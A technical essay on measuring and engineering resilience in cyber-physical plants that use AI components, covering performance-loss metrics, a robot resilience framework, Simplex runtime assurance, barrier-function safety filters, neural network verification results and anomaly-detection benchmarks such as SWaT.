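The idea comes from earthquake engineering. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, rated a community's infrastructure from 0 to 100 percent and measured the loss as the area between the curve and the 100 percent line:

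L = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from the earthquake until full recovery

If the earthquake does its damage at once and repairs proceed steadily, this area is a triangle. Its height is the initial damage and its base is the repair time. Halving either one halves the loss, so a city can compare the benefit of stronger bridges with that of more repair crews.

### Equal scores and unequal harm

Suppose a waterworks normally delivers 100 units an hour, or 1,000 units in ten hours, and the AI component that runs its pumps fails. The hospital, the fire service and other critical users together need 50 units an hour. The table compares three possible outcomes.

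| Case | Output over ten hours | Units delivered | Score | Time below 50 units an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 an hour for six hours, then a steady recovery over four | 520 | 0.52 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| B | 80 an hour throughout, from a fallback | 800 | 0.80 | None |
| C | Nothing for two hours, then normal | 800 | 0.80 | 2 hours |

Cases B and C have the same score, but critical users always have enough water in B and have no water for two hours in C.

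The ranking changes if only the first 50 units delivered each hour are counted. Case B then meets 100 percent of the critical need, A meets 87 percent and C meets 80 percent. The long partial shortage in A now scores higher than the short complete one in C, although A's overall score was much lower. Neither score includes the details that determine which shortage is worse in practice. A hospital with a full roof tank might get through two hours without supply. If it has no tank but needs only 20 units an hour, it would be better off in case A, as long as the utility can send it water first.

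### Measures made for cyber-physical systems

Clark and Zonouz, in *Cyber-Physical Resilience*, ask whether a plant can recover after an attacker has controlled part of it. They require toughness, which means that core functions keep working during an intrusion, and elasticity, which means that the system restores its other functions within a set limit on time, money or another resource.

They describe the plant with an equation:

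dx/dt = f(x, u, v)

Here x is the state of the plant, u is the control signal and v is whatever the attacker adds. The plant's normal state is x = 0, and its basin of attraction is the set of states from which the plant returns to normal without control or interference. The system is resilient if no possible attack could push the plant out of this basin by time T, when the defenders detect and remove the compromise.

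For example, suppose a chemical reactor cools by itself as long as it is less than 40 degrees too hot. Above that, the reaction produces heat faster than the reactor can lose it. If no command can heat the reactor by more than 2 degrees a minute, it can recover from any attack that the staff stop in less than 20 minutes. A longer attack might destroy it. The measure gives the staff a deadline for detection, which a score such as 0.80 does not.

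Standard robust control assumes that disturbances have limited energy and that the controller stays the same. Clark and Zonouz allow any disturbance of limited duration, and let the defenders change the controller once they have found the compromise. They also calculate the cost of bringing the plant back to normal. With one state and one control signal, it is

E = min ∫ (q·x² + r·u²) dt

where q is the weight given to deviation from normal and r is the weight given to control effort. For a linear plant without limits on its actuators, correcting twice the deviation costs four times as much.

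The formal condition depends only on the plant's state at time T. It ignores service lost before then, so a grid could leave a town without power for 19 minutes and still count as resilient. The performance curve measures the lost service but doesn't show how close the grid came to a collapse from which it could not recover.

Recovery also has to cover the physical equipment and the computers. An operator can close a circuit breaker that an attacker has opened, but the attacker can keep reopening it until someone cleans the compromised controller. The repeated openings would appear as a series of drops on a performance curve, and an evaluator who stops measuring at the first return to normal would miss the later ones.

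Grid researchers have not settled on one measure of resilience. *A Cyber-Physical Resilience Metric for Smart Grids* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and Smith, 2017) proposes one. *CP-TRAM* (Tushar, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2020) proposes another for transmission grids and notes that no method was yet widely accepted. *CP-SAM* (Venkataramanan, Hahn and Srivastava, 2020) assesses microgrids (small local grids) by their ability to supply critical loads. Researchers can use a measure of this sort to distinguish case B from case C.

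Engineers can also look for resilience in a system's structure before anything goes wrong. *Cyber-Physical Systems, a new formal paradigm to model redundancy and resiliency* (Lezoche and Panetto, 2018) uses formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that groups objects by the properties they share. An engineer fills in a grid of ones and zeros, with components as rows and attributes as columns. In a waterworks, a level sensor and a pair of flow meters might both have a one under "can give the tank's level", which makes them possible substitutes. The grid can reveal a function that only one component provides, but not how long switching to a substitute would take or whether one power cut would disable both components.

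### The framework behind RobResilience

Alberto Giaretta's *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* is about robots, which have to protect their own bodies as well as finish their tasks. Its measure of resilience is a yes-or-no result at each moment instead of a score for a whole disruption.

An engineer first rates how much each task depends on each device as 0 (not at all), 1 (important) or 2 (required). A second set of ratings covers physical goals such as avoiding collisions. An intrusion detection system, software that looks for signs of an attack, then gives each device d a confidence I(d) between 0 and 1 that it is compromised. The device joins the compromised set S if I(d) exceeds a threshold. In Giaretta's example, the threshold is 0.4 for required devices and 0.8 for the others, so a confidence of 0.5 puts a required camera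 in S but not a spare one.

Three conditions, or predicates, then determine the verdict:

- Tolerable disruption: δ(S) = 1 if S contains no device that a current task or goal requires.
- Tolerable degradation: γ(S) = 1 if the performance score ψ(S) is at least the threshold θ(S). The threshold is stricter if S contains a required device.
- Feasible mitigation: μ(S) = 1 if the robot can remove some devices M from S, by isolating or replacing them for example, so that δ and γ both equal 1 for the devices that remain.

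The robot is resilient if δ and γ both equal 1, or if μ equals 1. Otherwise it has to stop or move to a safe state. This rule works as a definition, although Giaretta presents it as a theorem. The proof shows only that the rule fits the earlier definitions.

In his example, a robot with eight cameras and four arms has to fetch a blue cube without hitting anything. An attack disables two spare cameras and a spare arm. The robot still has everything it requires, and its assumed performance of 0.95 is above the ordinary threshold of 0.75, so it continues the task. If the attack also disables the required camera, δ becomes 0, even though the assumed performance of 0.90 is still above the stricter threshold of 0.85. The robot then gives that camera's role to a spare and is judged resilient again.

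The definitions have two odd consequences. First, the compromised set after the repair is again two cameras and an arm, as in the milder attack, so the performance score is the same even though the robot now has five working cameras instead of six. Second, the stricter threshold can never change whether the robot stops. It applies only when a required device is compromised, and in that case δ is already 0. Any successful repair must remove every required device from S, which restores the ordinary threshold.

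### Eight attacks on a simulated robot

Imrell, Miotto and colleagues programmed the framework for *RobResilience* and tested it on a PR2, a wheeled service robot with two arms, in the Webots simulator. The robot's tasks were to drive to a goal, pick up a water bottle, or pick it up and carry it to another table. The attacks were messages that stopped or slowed chosen parts of the simulated robot, and did not exploit real software flaws.

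The framework leaves the performance score open, so they chose

ψ(S) = e^−(a·m + b·n)

where m is the number of compromised devices that the task requires and n is the number of other compromised devices. The coefficients a and b, which they call degradation rates, set how much performance each loss costs.

The table shows the eight scenarios. The wheels were required and the arms were not.

| Scenario | Parts attacked | Mitigation | Reported ψ | Outcome |
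|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both arms, with b = 0.04 | None | 0.93 | Done |
| 2a | Both arms, with b = 0.20 | None | 0.67 | Halted |
| 2b | Both arms, with b = 0.20 | Left arm restored | 0.67, then 0.81 | Done |
| 3a | Left wheels | None | Not given | Halted after about 103 seconds |
| 3b | Wheels, arms and grippers | Available for all | Not given | Done in the text, halted in the summary table |
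| 3c | Left wheels | None | 0.86 | Halted |
| 4a | Left wheels, then left arm | None | 0.7 | Halted |
| 4b | Left wheels, then left arm | Left wheels restored | 0.7, then above 0.8 | Done, 1.8 seconds late |

Scenarios 1 and 2a differ only in the coefficient b. In both, the attack stopped the same two arms while the robot was driving, and the performance threshold was 0.72. The robot passed with b at 0.04 and failed with b at 0.20. Under the formula, the result changes from pass to fail when b reaches about 0.164. The researchers chose b rather than deriving it from how well the robot drove with its arms stopped.

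The recorded outcomes aren't an independent check either. If the robot finishes its task while the verdict is "not resilient", the software changes the result from "done" to "halted". An independent check would require separate measurements of whether the robot reached its goal, how long it took and whether it hit anything.

In scenario 2b, the software restored only the left arm. That was enough to bring the score back above 0.72, so the right arm stayed under attack. The framework only requires a repair to be good enough, and a robot that passes may have little capacity left to withstand the next attack.

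Some of the published numbers conflict, which matters because the study is meant to show that a program follows its definitions. For scenario 3a, the parameter table gives a = 0.4 and a stricter threshold of 0.99. One compromised set of wheels then gives a score of 0.67, so degradation should be intolerable, but the paper reports it as tolerable. This doesn't affect the verdict, because losing the wheels with no repair available already halts the robot. The values of b for scenarios 1 and 4b also seem to be swapped in the table, because the reported scores fit the formula only if these values are exchanged. With the table's value of b, 0.2, scenario 1 would score 0.67 and the robot would halt instead of finishing its task.

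The researchers also made detection perfect by setting both detection thresholds to 0, so every attacked device entered S. They acknowledge that this breaks the framework's rule that the threshold for required devices must be lower. Their tests also use symbolic attacks and repairs that always work, but they consider perfect detection the most pressing simplification to address. In their program, the detector draws a random number between 0 and 1 only once per attack and registers the attack only if the number exceeds the threshold. With Giaretta's thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, it would miss 40 percent of attacks on required devices and 80 percent of attacks on the others. If it missed an attack on the wheels, S would be empty and the verdict would be "resilient" even though the robot was standing still.

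A false alarm could also stop a healthy robot if the detector wrongly flagged the wheels and no mitigation was available. Giaretta's framework does not model either kind of error. It also assumes that the engineer's ratings are correct and complete, so if the engineer rated a required camera as a spare, its loss might not stop the robot.

The search for a repair may become slow on larger machines because the program lists every combination of compromised devices it could restore. Six compromised devices give 64 combinations, but thirty give more than a billion, and a robot about to hit a wall can't wait for a search that long.

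### Choosing the thresholds and the time window

A performance score depends on when the evaluator stops measuring. Three hours into the waterworks example, the partial shortage in case A scores 0.40 and the total outage in case C scores 0.33. After ten hours, C scores much higher than A. If the fallback in case B stays at 80 units for twenty hours, its score is still 0.80, while C's has risen to 0.90. Over a 30-day month, even case A scores above 0.99, so a utility that reports monthly averages could claim almost perfect service for a month that included a day with very little water.

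One defence is to fix the window before the disruption, based on how long users can cope. A hospital with four hours of stored water can cope with a three-hour outage but not a five-hour one, so a four-hour window would be easier to justify than a month-long one. The people who will go without service should also define the critical need, since a hospital knows better than its water utility how much water its patients need.

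The definition of normal service needs the same care. Suppose the waterworks delivered 90 units an hour before it installed the AI and 100 afterwards. If the AI fails and the old controls again deliver 90, the score is 0.90 relative to service with the AI, but the town has lost nothing relative to service before it. The loss is real, though, if new homes were built because the extra water was available. An evaluator can report both comparisons.

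Other measures also contain judgments that look like technical choices. In Clark and Zonouz's cost formula, a low weight on deviation can keep the total low even when a disturbance is long. For the robot, Imrell, Miotto and colleagues set the thresholds and ratings in a configuration file before each run. They suggest that machine learning could set these values using simulations. That would save work, but the robot's test of resilience would then depend on another learned component, whose errors could let the robot keep moving when it should stop.

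### A failure of the AI or a failure of the plant

A performance curve shows that output fell but not why. A burst pipe and a faulty pumping model can produce the same curve and the same resilience score.

An engineer could separate the causes by simulating a broken pump twice, once with the AI running and once with the older controls. If the town loses 200 units with the AI and 300 without it, the AI has reduced the loss from that disruption by 100 units. To test what happens when the AI itself fails, the engineer would have to leave the pumps intact and feed the model a false reading or switch it off.

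Clark and Zonouz offer a way to isolate one controller in the mathematics. For a plant with several controllers, they write

dx/dt = f(x) + B·u + E·v

B describes how the healthy controllers act on the plant, and E describes how the compromised ones do. Even without an attacker, an engineer could put the AI-run controller in E and treat its commands as the worst that the valve or motor could physically carry out, without having to predict how the neural network might fail. The calculation would give the longest time the plant could tolerate bad commands, although it might be too pessimistic, since few faulty models output the worst possible command at every moment.

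The deadline helps only if somebody notices the failure in time. Clark and Zonouz assume that defenders discover attacks through signs of intrusion in the computers, not through the attacks' effects on the plant. A model that has drifted leaves no such signs. In the reactor example, the staff might get no alarm when the 19 minutes began.

The robot framework in *RobResilience* has the same gap. An engineer could list the robot's vision model as a required device, and tampering with it might then trigger a halt. But the detector looks for things like known malware and floods of network traffic, and the framework excludes wear and accidental faults. If window glare made a vision model that no one had tampered with miss a glass door, I(d) could stay at 0 and the robot would count as resilient until the collision.

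## Proofs and architectures that limit what an AI component can do

Engineers can limit what a neural network's commands do to the plant even when they cannot predict those commands. They usually do this by putting simpler software or hardware between the network and the plant. For some networks, they can also prove that the output stays within bounds for every input in a stated range.

### The Simplex architecture

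The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller that nobody has proved safe. It pairs this high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, with a high-assurance controller simple enough to verify. The simple controller may waste energy or run the plant slowly, but it keeps the process within its limits. A decision module, which engineers also have to verify, selects which controller's commands reach the equipment. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that such protection becomes more important as controllers begin to include unverified machine learning.

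At each check, the decision module goes through the same steps:

1. It takes in the sensor readings and the AI's latest command.
2. It works out which states the plant could reach before the next check if the command goes ahead.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the plant within its limits from all of those states, the AI's command goes to the equipment.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.
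5. Once the plant is well within its limits again, the AI can resume control.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the simple controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. A car five metres from a wall at 100 kilometres an hour is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can't stop it in time. The switch therefore has to happen while the state is still recoverable. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the software waits between checks.

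The decision module monitors the plant and responds to a bad command in the same way whether the cause is drift, poisoned training data or an ordinary software bug.

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which checks a component's commands during operation and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought in which the case for safety rests mostly on the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. Engineers can then use an advanced controller that they could not certify with current methods.

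### When to close the valve

Suppose an AI component controls the inlet valve of a tank 10 metres deep. The level can rise by up to 0.5 metres a minute, and the valve takes two minutes to close. The software checks the level every 0.2 minutes, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.2 metres in either direction. The simple controller only closes the valve.

The switching level follows from working back from the rim:

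- While the valve closes, the water can rise 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 m.
- Between two checks, it can rise 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 m.
- The sensor may read 0.2 m too low.

10 − 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 8.7 m

In the worst case, the sensor reads just under 8.7 metres when the water is at almost 8.9. The AI keeps control until the next check, when the level has reached 9.0 metres. The valve then starts to close, and the water rises to the rim before it stops. These figures are based on full inflow until the valve is shut, so the real peak would probably be lower.

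This protection prevents the AI from using the top 13 percent of the tank, mostly because the valve closes slowly. A valve that closed in one minute would make another half a metre usable, while checking the level ten times as often would add only 9 centimetres.

A separate rule must decide when the AI regains control. If it did so as soon as the reading fell below 8.7 metres, a faulty AI could make the valve open and close continually. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which considers Simplex for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, lets the AI resume control only when the system is safe and stable. For the tank, this might mean waiting until the level falls to 8 metres. Even if the AI never recovered and kept filling the tank, the water level would rise and fall but stay below the rim, and the town would still have water.

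If the sensor reads 1.5 metres too low, a reading of 8.7 metres means the true level is 10.2 metres and the tank has already overflowed. The reading may never reach 8.7 metres, because water running over the rim can't rise much higher. The sensor would then stay near 8.5 metres and the valve would stay open. The proof is still valid under its assumptions, but one of them was that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres.

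### Switching rules for more complicated plants

A car is more complex than the tank, with its one level and one valve, because it has a position, a speed and a heading, and shares the road with others. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) handles this by calculating a car's reachable set, the states it could get into over a short period. If that set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set, a safety controller takes over. The safety controller's response has to suit the situation, since braking to a halt may be safe on an empty street and dangerous on a motorway.

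These calculations may need more computing power than a small controller has. Engineers can instead work out the switching formula in advance, which makes each check quick. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), such formulas are only as good as the certificates they are based on and can be overcautious when those certificates are restrictive.

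Sometimes even the backup controller is too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that replaces advance verification with checks during operation. In such designs, the software examines a whole sequence of future commands before letting the next one through, and keeps the last sequence that passed in case a new one fails or the check runs out of time. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally output unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

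A large plant may have hundreds of loops, and the number of combined states grows too fast for a single calculation. The component-based version of Simplex gives each part a contract. For example, the tank's switching rule could assume that the pump never raises the level by more than 0.5 metres a minute, and the pump's own controller would have to guarantee it. Engineers can then check each part separately, as long as every assumption has a matching guarantee.

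### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Simplex takes all control away from the AI when the plant nears a limit. A safety filter leaves the AI in control but changes any command that would bring the plant too close to the limit too fast.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures how much safety margin the plant has in state x. The plant is safe as long as h(x) is zero or more. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state the controller has some available command u for which

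dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows with the margin. The plant may approach the limit, but its approach must slow as the margin shrinks and stop at the limit. Ames and colleagues show that any suitably smooth controller whose commands always meet this condition keeps the plant in the safe region.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

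minimise ½‖u − u_AI‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the AI's command, u_AI. If u_AI is already permitted, the filter passes it unchanged.

On the tank, the margin is h = 10 − x, where x is the level in metres. If the engineer chooses α(h) = 0.25h, the condition becomes

dx/dt ≤ 0.25 × (10 − x)

When the water level is 7 metres, the filter allows a rise of up to 0.75 metres a minute. The water can't rise that fast, so the filter has no effect. At 9 metres the limit is 0.25 metres a minute, so the filter reduces an AI command of 0.4 to 0.25 and leaves a command of 0.1 unchanged.

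The factor of 0.25 has to suit the valve's closing speed. If the flow falls evenly as the valve closes, the valve can reduce the rate of rise by 0.25 metres a minute for each minute of closing. With a factor of 0.25, the filter never requires the valve to close at more than half its maximum speed. With a factor of 2, the filter would do nothing until the water reached 9.75 metres and then require the valve to close four times as fast as it can, so the tank would overflow. Ames and colleagues' simplest filter assumes that commands have no physical limits, and they treat limited actuators separately. A real filter on the tank would also need to allow for sensor error and the time between checks.

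The condition also helps the plant recover if noise or an error in the plant model pushes it out of the safe region. There, h is negative, and the condition requires the margin to grow again. Suppose operators set the limit at a 9-metre mark instead of the rim. At 9.2 metres, the level would have to fall by at least 0.05 metres a minute, which is possible only if the town draws enough water.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industry with one setting for how strongly it intervenes. Its guarantee holds if disturbances stay within stated bounds. The paper also describes a faster, learned approximation for controllers with little time to calculate, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version. A plant that used the approximation would be using one learned component to limit another.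 Filters can also chatter, switching their output rapidly between values, which could wear out a large valve.

Ames and colleagues recall a distinction in computer science between safety, meaning that bad things do not happen, and liveness, meaning that good things eventually do. The overflow condition covers only safety, since a filter that kept the inlet shut forever would meet it. To protect the town's supply, engineers could also require the level to stay above, say, 3 metres. If demand exceeds the inflow for long enough, no command can meet this second requirement, and the utility needs a plan for rationing water.

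### Proofs about the network itself

Engineers can also examine the neural network directly. A verification tool takes a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and tries to prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X. It finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Testing, by contrast, can miss an input that fails even after trying a million inputs from X.

Many tools work with ranges instead of single numbers. If a neuron outputs the larger of 0 and 2a − b, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 0 and 2. The tool carries such ranges from layer to layer until it has bounds on the final output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Ten rounds of splitting every case in two produces 1,024 cases, which is one reason some questions take so long.

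Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular and 6 extended sets (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The totals are a poor measure of progress because the problems change from year to year.

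The table gives the winner's 2026 results for several sets, most of them related to physical equipment.

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs covered | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ranges of five values describing the aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Certify that simple control systems stay safe | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within set bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
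| Keep a simulated drone stable | 275 | Bands of states within a stated region | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Predict settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Electricity demand near a known workable pattern | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Mostly changes to selected sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to the pixels of a photograph | 0 | 36 | 9 |
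| Classify general photographs | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels of a photograph | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first posed the aircraft network problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The network sizes in the table are a poor guide to how much each proof covers. The largest network, with 138 million parameters, passed every test, but each proof covers only changes to one photograph, so it doesn't show that the network would recognise the same object from another angle. The proofs that cover every state within set bounds are for networks with no more than 4,000 parameters. These proofs also include the physical system's behaviour, whereas the aircraft proofs cover only the network's advice, not whether the aircraft then avoid a collision.

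For the power grid, the tool checked whether the predicted settings could break limits on things like line loads and voltage by more than a chosen tolerance. The test had been adjusted so that a simple automated search would not easily find violations, but verification still found six. The 62 proofs hold for demand close to one known pattern, so the grid's operators would have no guarantee if a heatwave pushed demand outside that range.

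For traffic signs, no tool could prove in any of the 45 cases that altered images wouldn't fool the network, and the winning tool found images that did in 36 of them. The test used only three photographs for each of three networks, too few to estimate how often such failures would happen on the road.

Training a network to be easier to verify can help, but accuracy may be low. In one set of image classifiers, a network trained to resist larger pixel changes classified 57 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and the tool could certify a correct answer for only 35 percent. Of 60 hard problems drawn from this set, the winner settled 38.

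Ladner and colleagues also tested small networks, each with about 4,000 parameters, that sort sentences for chatbots. A larger language model first turned the sentences into numbers, and the proofs do not cover that model. The proofs therefore give little support to claims about the language models that operators might consult in a control room.

A proof also relies on the tool being correct. The organisers recorded incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a set of image networks, while the winner proved 123. However, the designers of that set had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that labelled every problem safe would have got the same score as ACT.

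Rounding can also lead to contradictory results. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, one tool proved 34 cases safe and another reported 17 counterexamples, so the tools disagreed on at least one case. This is probably because the rules accept a counterexample that misses the exact condition by up to 0.0001. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

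### Spares that fail together

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. If the spares are identical, such as PLCs running the same software, an attacker can cause the same fault in all of them at once, a common-mode failure. Diversity, or making the spares different, can prevent this if they differ in whatever would cause the failure, according to *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, a chapter by Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues submitted to a US government consultation on resilience.

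One design they describe, BFT++, runs versions of the same control program that a compiler has arranged differently in memory. Malicious input that takes over one version will probably crash another, and the crash acts as an alarm. A backup controller receives its inputs through a queue, a few cycles late, so the software can delete the malicious input before the backup processes it. For this to work,

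T_crash ≤ D × T_sc ≤ T_d − T_r

T_crash is the time from attack to crash, D is the number of places in the queue, and T_sc is the length of a control cycle. T_d is how long the plant can go without control, and T_r is the time needed to restore control. Suppose a cycle takes 0.1 seconds, the plant can go without control for 2 seconds, and restoring control takes 0.5 seconds. The queue can have at most 15 places, and if it has all 15, the crash has to happen within 1.5 seconds of the attack. A tank whose state changes slowly allows much more time than a drone does.

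BFT++ wouldn't correct a neural network's own mistakes, because two differently compiled copies of a network calculate essentially the same output. Another design in the chapter, YOLO, periodically restarts the controller from a clean copy of its software. This removes an intruder from memory, but if someone poisoned the model's training data, the clean copy contains the same error.

Using two different models is better, but they may still fail together if they learned from similar data. Suppose each of two fault detectors misses 1 fault in 100. The chance that both miss a fault is

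P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

If detectors A and B each miss 1 in 100 faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1 fault in 10,000. If B instead misses half of the faults that A misses, both will miss 1 in 200, which is fifty times as many. This could easily happen if both detectors learned from five years of records that contain no frozen inlet pipe, or if a technician mislabelled the same faults in both training sets. Even using a very different network design for one detector would not make up for examples missing from the data.

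Engineers should therefore count the faults that both models miss instead of multiplying their error rates. That count will still be too low if the test data have the same gaps. A check that uses other information, such as comparing the tank's level with its flow meter readings, may be more useful than a second model.

### When the plant model or the sensors are wrong

All these guarantees depend on an accurate model of the plant and accurate sensor readings, which is a serious limitation. Suppose the utility installs a larger pump, and the tank's level can now rise by 0.8 metres a minute. With the old switching level of 8.7 metres, the water could need a tank 10.66 metres high in the worst case, even though the software would still run exactly as its designers had proved it would. Mertoguno and colleagues similarly point out that formal proofs usually compare one model with another, rather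 than with the physical system or even the program running on the chip.

Sensors are a harder problem because attackers can forge their readings, as experiments in test plants have shown. Barbeau and colleagues suggest that statistical monitoring may help distinguish an intrusion from an ordinary disturbance, but the controller has to choose a command before anyone has finished investigating.

One reply is to use more cautious bounds. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended barrier functions to plants that behave somewhat differently from their models. For the tank, the engineer could allow for a sensor error of 1.5 metres and a rise of 0.8 metres a minute. The switch would then have to happen at 6.74 metres, and the AI could no longer use about a third of the tank. This may be reasonable for known imperfections in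 a sensor or pump, but it works less well against an attacker, who can forge an error larger than any bound the engineer chose.

Resilient state estimation is meant to find the plant's true state even when some sensor readings are false. The software predicts each reading from the plant's recent behaviour and its other sensors. If a reading differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold, the software rejects it and uses an estimate instead. Mertoguno and colleagues give the example of a drone that loses its inertial sensor and estimates its orientation from changes in position.

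The tank's flow meters could expose a level reading that suddenly fell by 1.5 metres. A reading that drifted by a centimetre an hour would be harder to catch, because small errors in the flow meters also add up. If the software had three separate estimates of the level, it could use the middle one, which stays close to the true level if one estimate is false but not if two are false in the same direction. Mertoguno and colleagues consider it difficult to compromise several sensors at once when they measure different things in different ways. A spare sensor of the same type offers less protection, because a sound that disturbs one gyroscope will probably disturb the other.

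The most convincing response is protection that shares nothing with the controls, such as the tank's float switch. If the sensor reads 1.5 metres too low, a float switch set at 9 metres trips when the sensor reads 7.5 metres, and under the original assumptions the water stops rising by 10 metres. The switch needs its own wiring and preferably its own valve, because a stuck shared valve would disable both systems. An overflow pipe needs no valve or electricity, but it wastes water.

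Mertoguno and colleagues describe an electronic version for vehicles, an added control unit that outsiders cannot connect to. It repeats the main controller's calculations and compares the results. Its isolation protects it from intruders, but a unit with the same neural network as the main controller would repeat that network's mistakes.

### Where AI belongs in the plant

Mertoguno and colleagues propose a test for deciding where to use neural networks. Neural networks suit applications with "statistical utility", where only average performance matters and people can tolerate occasional mistakes. If a single mistake matters, the system also needs a way to detect it and a way to handle it. On the tank, the decision module and the simple controller do these jobs.

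The physical process responds slowly, which limits the effect of a brief error. If an AI wrongly holds the tank's valve open for one cycle of 0.2 minutes, the water rises by at most 10 centimetres. Errors that last are more dangerous. Mertoguno and colleagues expect a system of many devices to cope with them only if their effects are visible and the other devices can adapt, or an operator can step in.

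They also recommend restricting commands by operating mode. For instance, a ship's control system can block the command to drop anchor while the ship is moving faster than 5 knots. The same rule would stop an AI autopilot from dropping anchor at full speed, without anyone having to analyse the network.

Whether an AI component passes the test of statistical utility depends on the consequences of an error as well as the type of task. A forecast of when a pump needs maintenance usually passes, since a wrong date may only lead to an unnecessary inspection. A forecast of electricity demand also passes on most days, but it needs a check during an event like the Quebec heatwave, even if its average accuracy over the year is excellent.

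## Experiments on AI that detects faults and attacks

A backup controller or an operator can respond to a false sensor reading only after something detects it, often an anomaly detector. This software learns the normal patterns in a plant's readings and raises an alarm when the readings deviate from them. Researchers have proposed hundreds of detectors and tested most of them on recordings from a few small test plants or simulators.

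### From sensor readings to an alarm

Most detectors learn only from normal operation, because recordings of real attacks are scarce. Some predict the next reading from earlier ones. Others, such as autoencoders, compress all the current readings into a few numbers and then try to rebuild them, which works well for familiar patterns and badly for unfamiliar ones. In both cases the software compares what it expected, ŷ, with what the sensors report, y:

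r = y − ŷ

It then turns the differences r, called residuals, into a single score s, and raises an alarm if s is above a threshold τ.

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, present a detector called GeCo that fits simple equations to past data. For one water tank, it found

predicted level = previous level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

Suppose the level sensor sticks while the inflow meter reads 2.5 and nothing flows out. Every reading is then 0.489 below its predicted value. One gap could be noise, so GeCo adds up recent deviations. With a threshold of 10, the alarm would sound at the 21st step, ignoring the lower weight GeCo can give older deviations. The alarm also identifies the sensor, so an operator knows where to look.

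The threshold determines how often the detector is wrong. *PhaseNet++* (2026) sets it at the 99th percentile of the scores on its validation data. If those data represent normal operation, about 1 percent of normal readings will raise false alarms.

### SWaT and other test plants

The best-known test plant is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces five gallons (about 19 litres) of treated water a minute in six stages, according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026). Its operators ran it normally for seven days and then staged 36 attacks over four days. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes some attacks meant to overflow or drain tanks and others meant to break pipes or stop filtration. *SRLR* (2025) reports that the dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators and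 contains about 495,000 training samples and 449,919 test samples. About 12 percent of the test samples come from periods of attack.

| Dataset | Process | Channels | What detectors have to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment | 51 | 36 staged attacks |
| WADI | Water distribution, with pumps and elevated reservoirs | 127 | 15 attack periods |
| HAI | Power generation and water treatment, partly simulated | 79 in one version | Staged attacks |
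| Tennessee Eastman | Simulated chemical plant | 53 | Process faults |

Researchers usually report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacked samples that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Point adjustment

Many studies change the detector's output before they calculate F1. Under a rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags one sample of an attack gets credit for every sample of it. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that after a single correct alarm, a human operator can examine the period and find the rest of the anomaly. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rule raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

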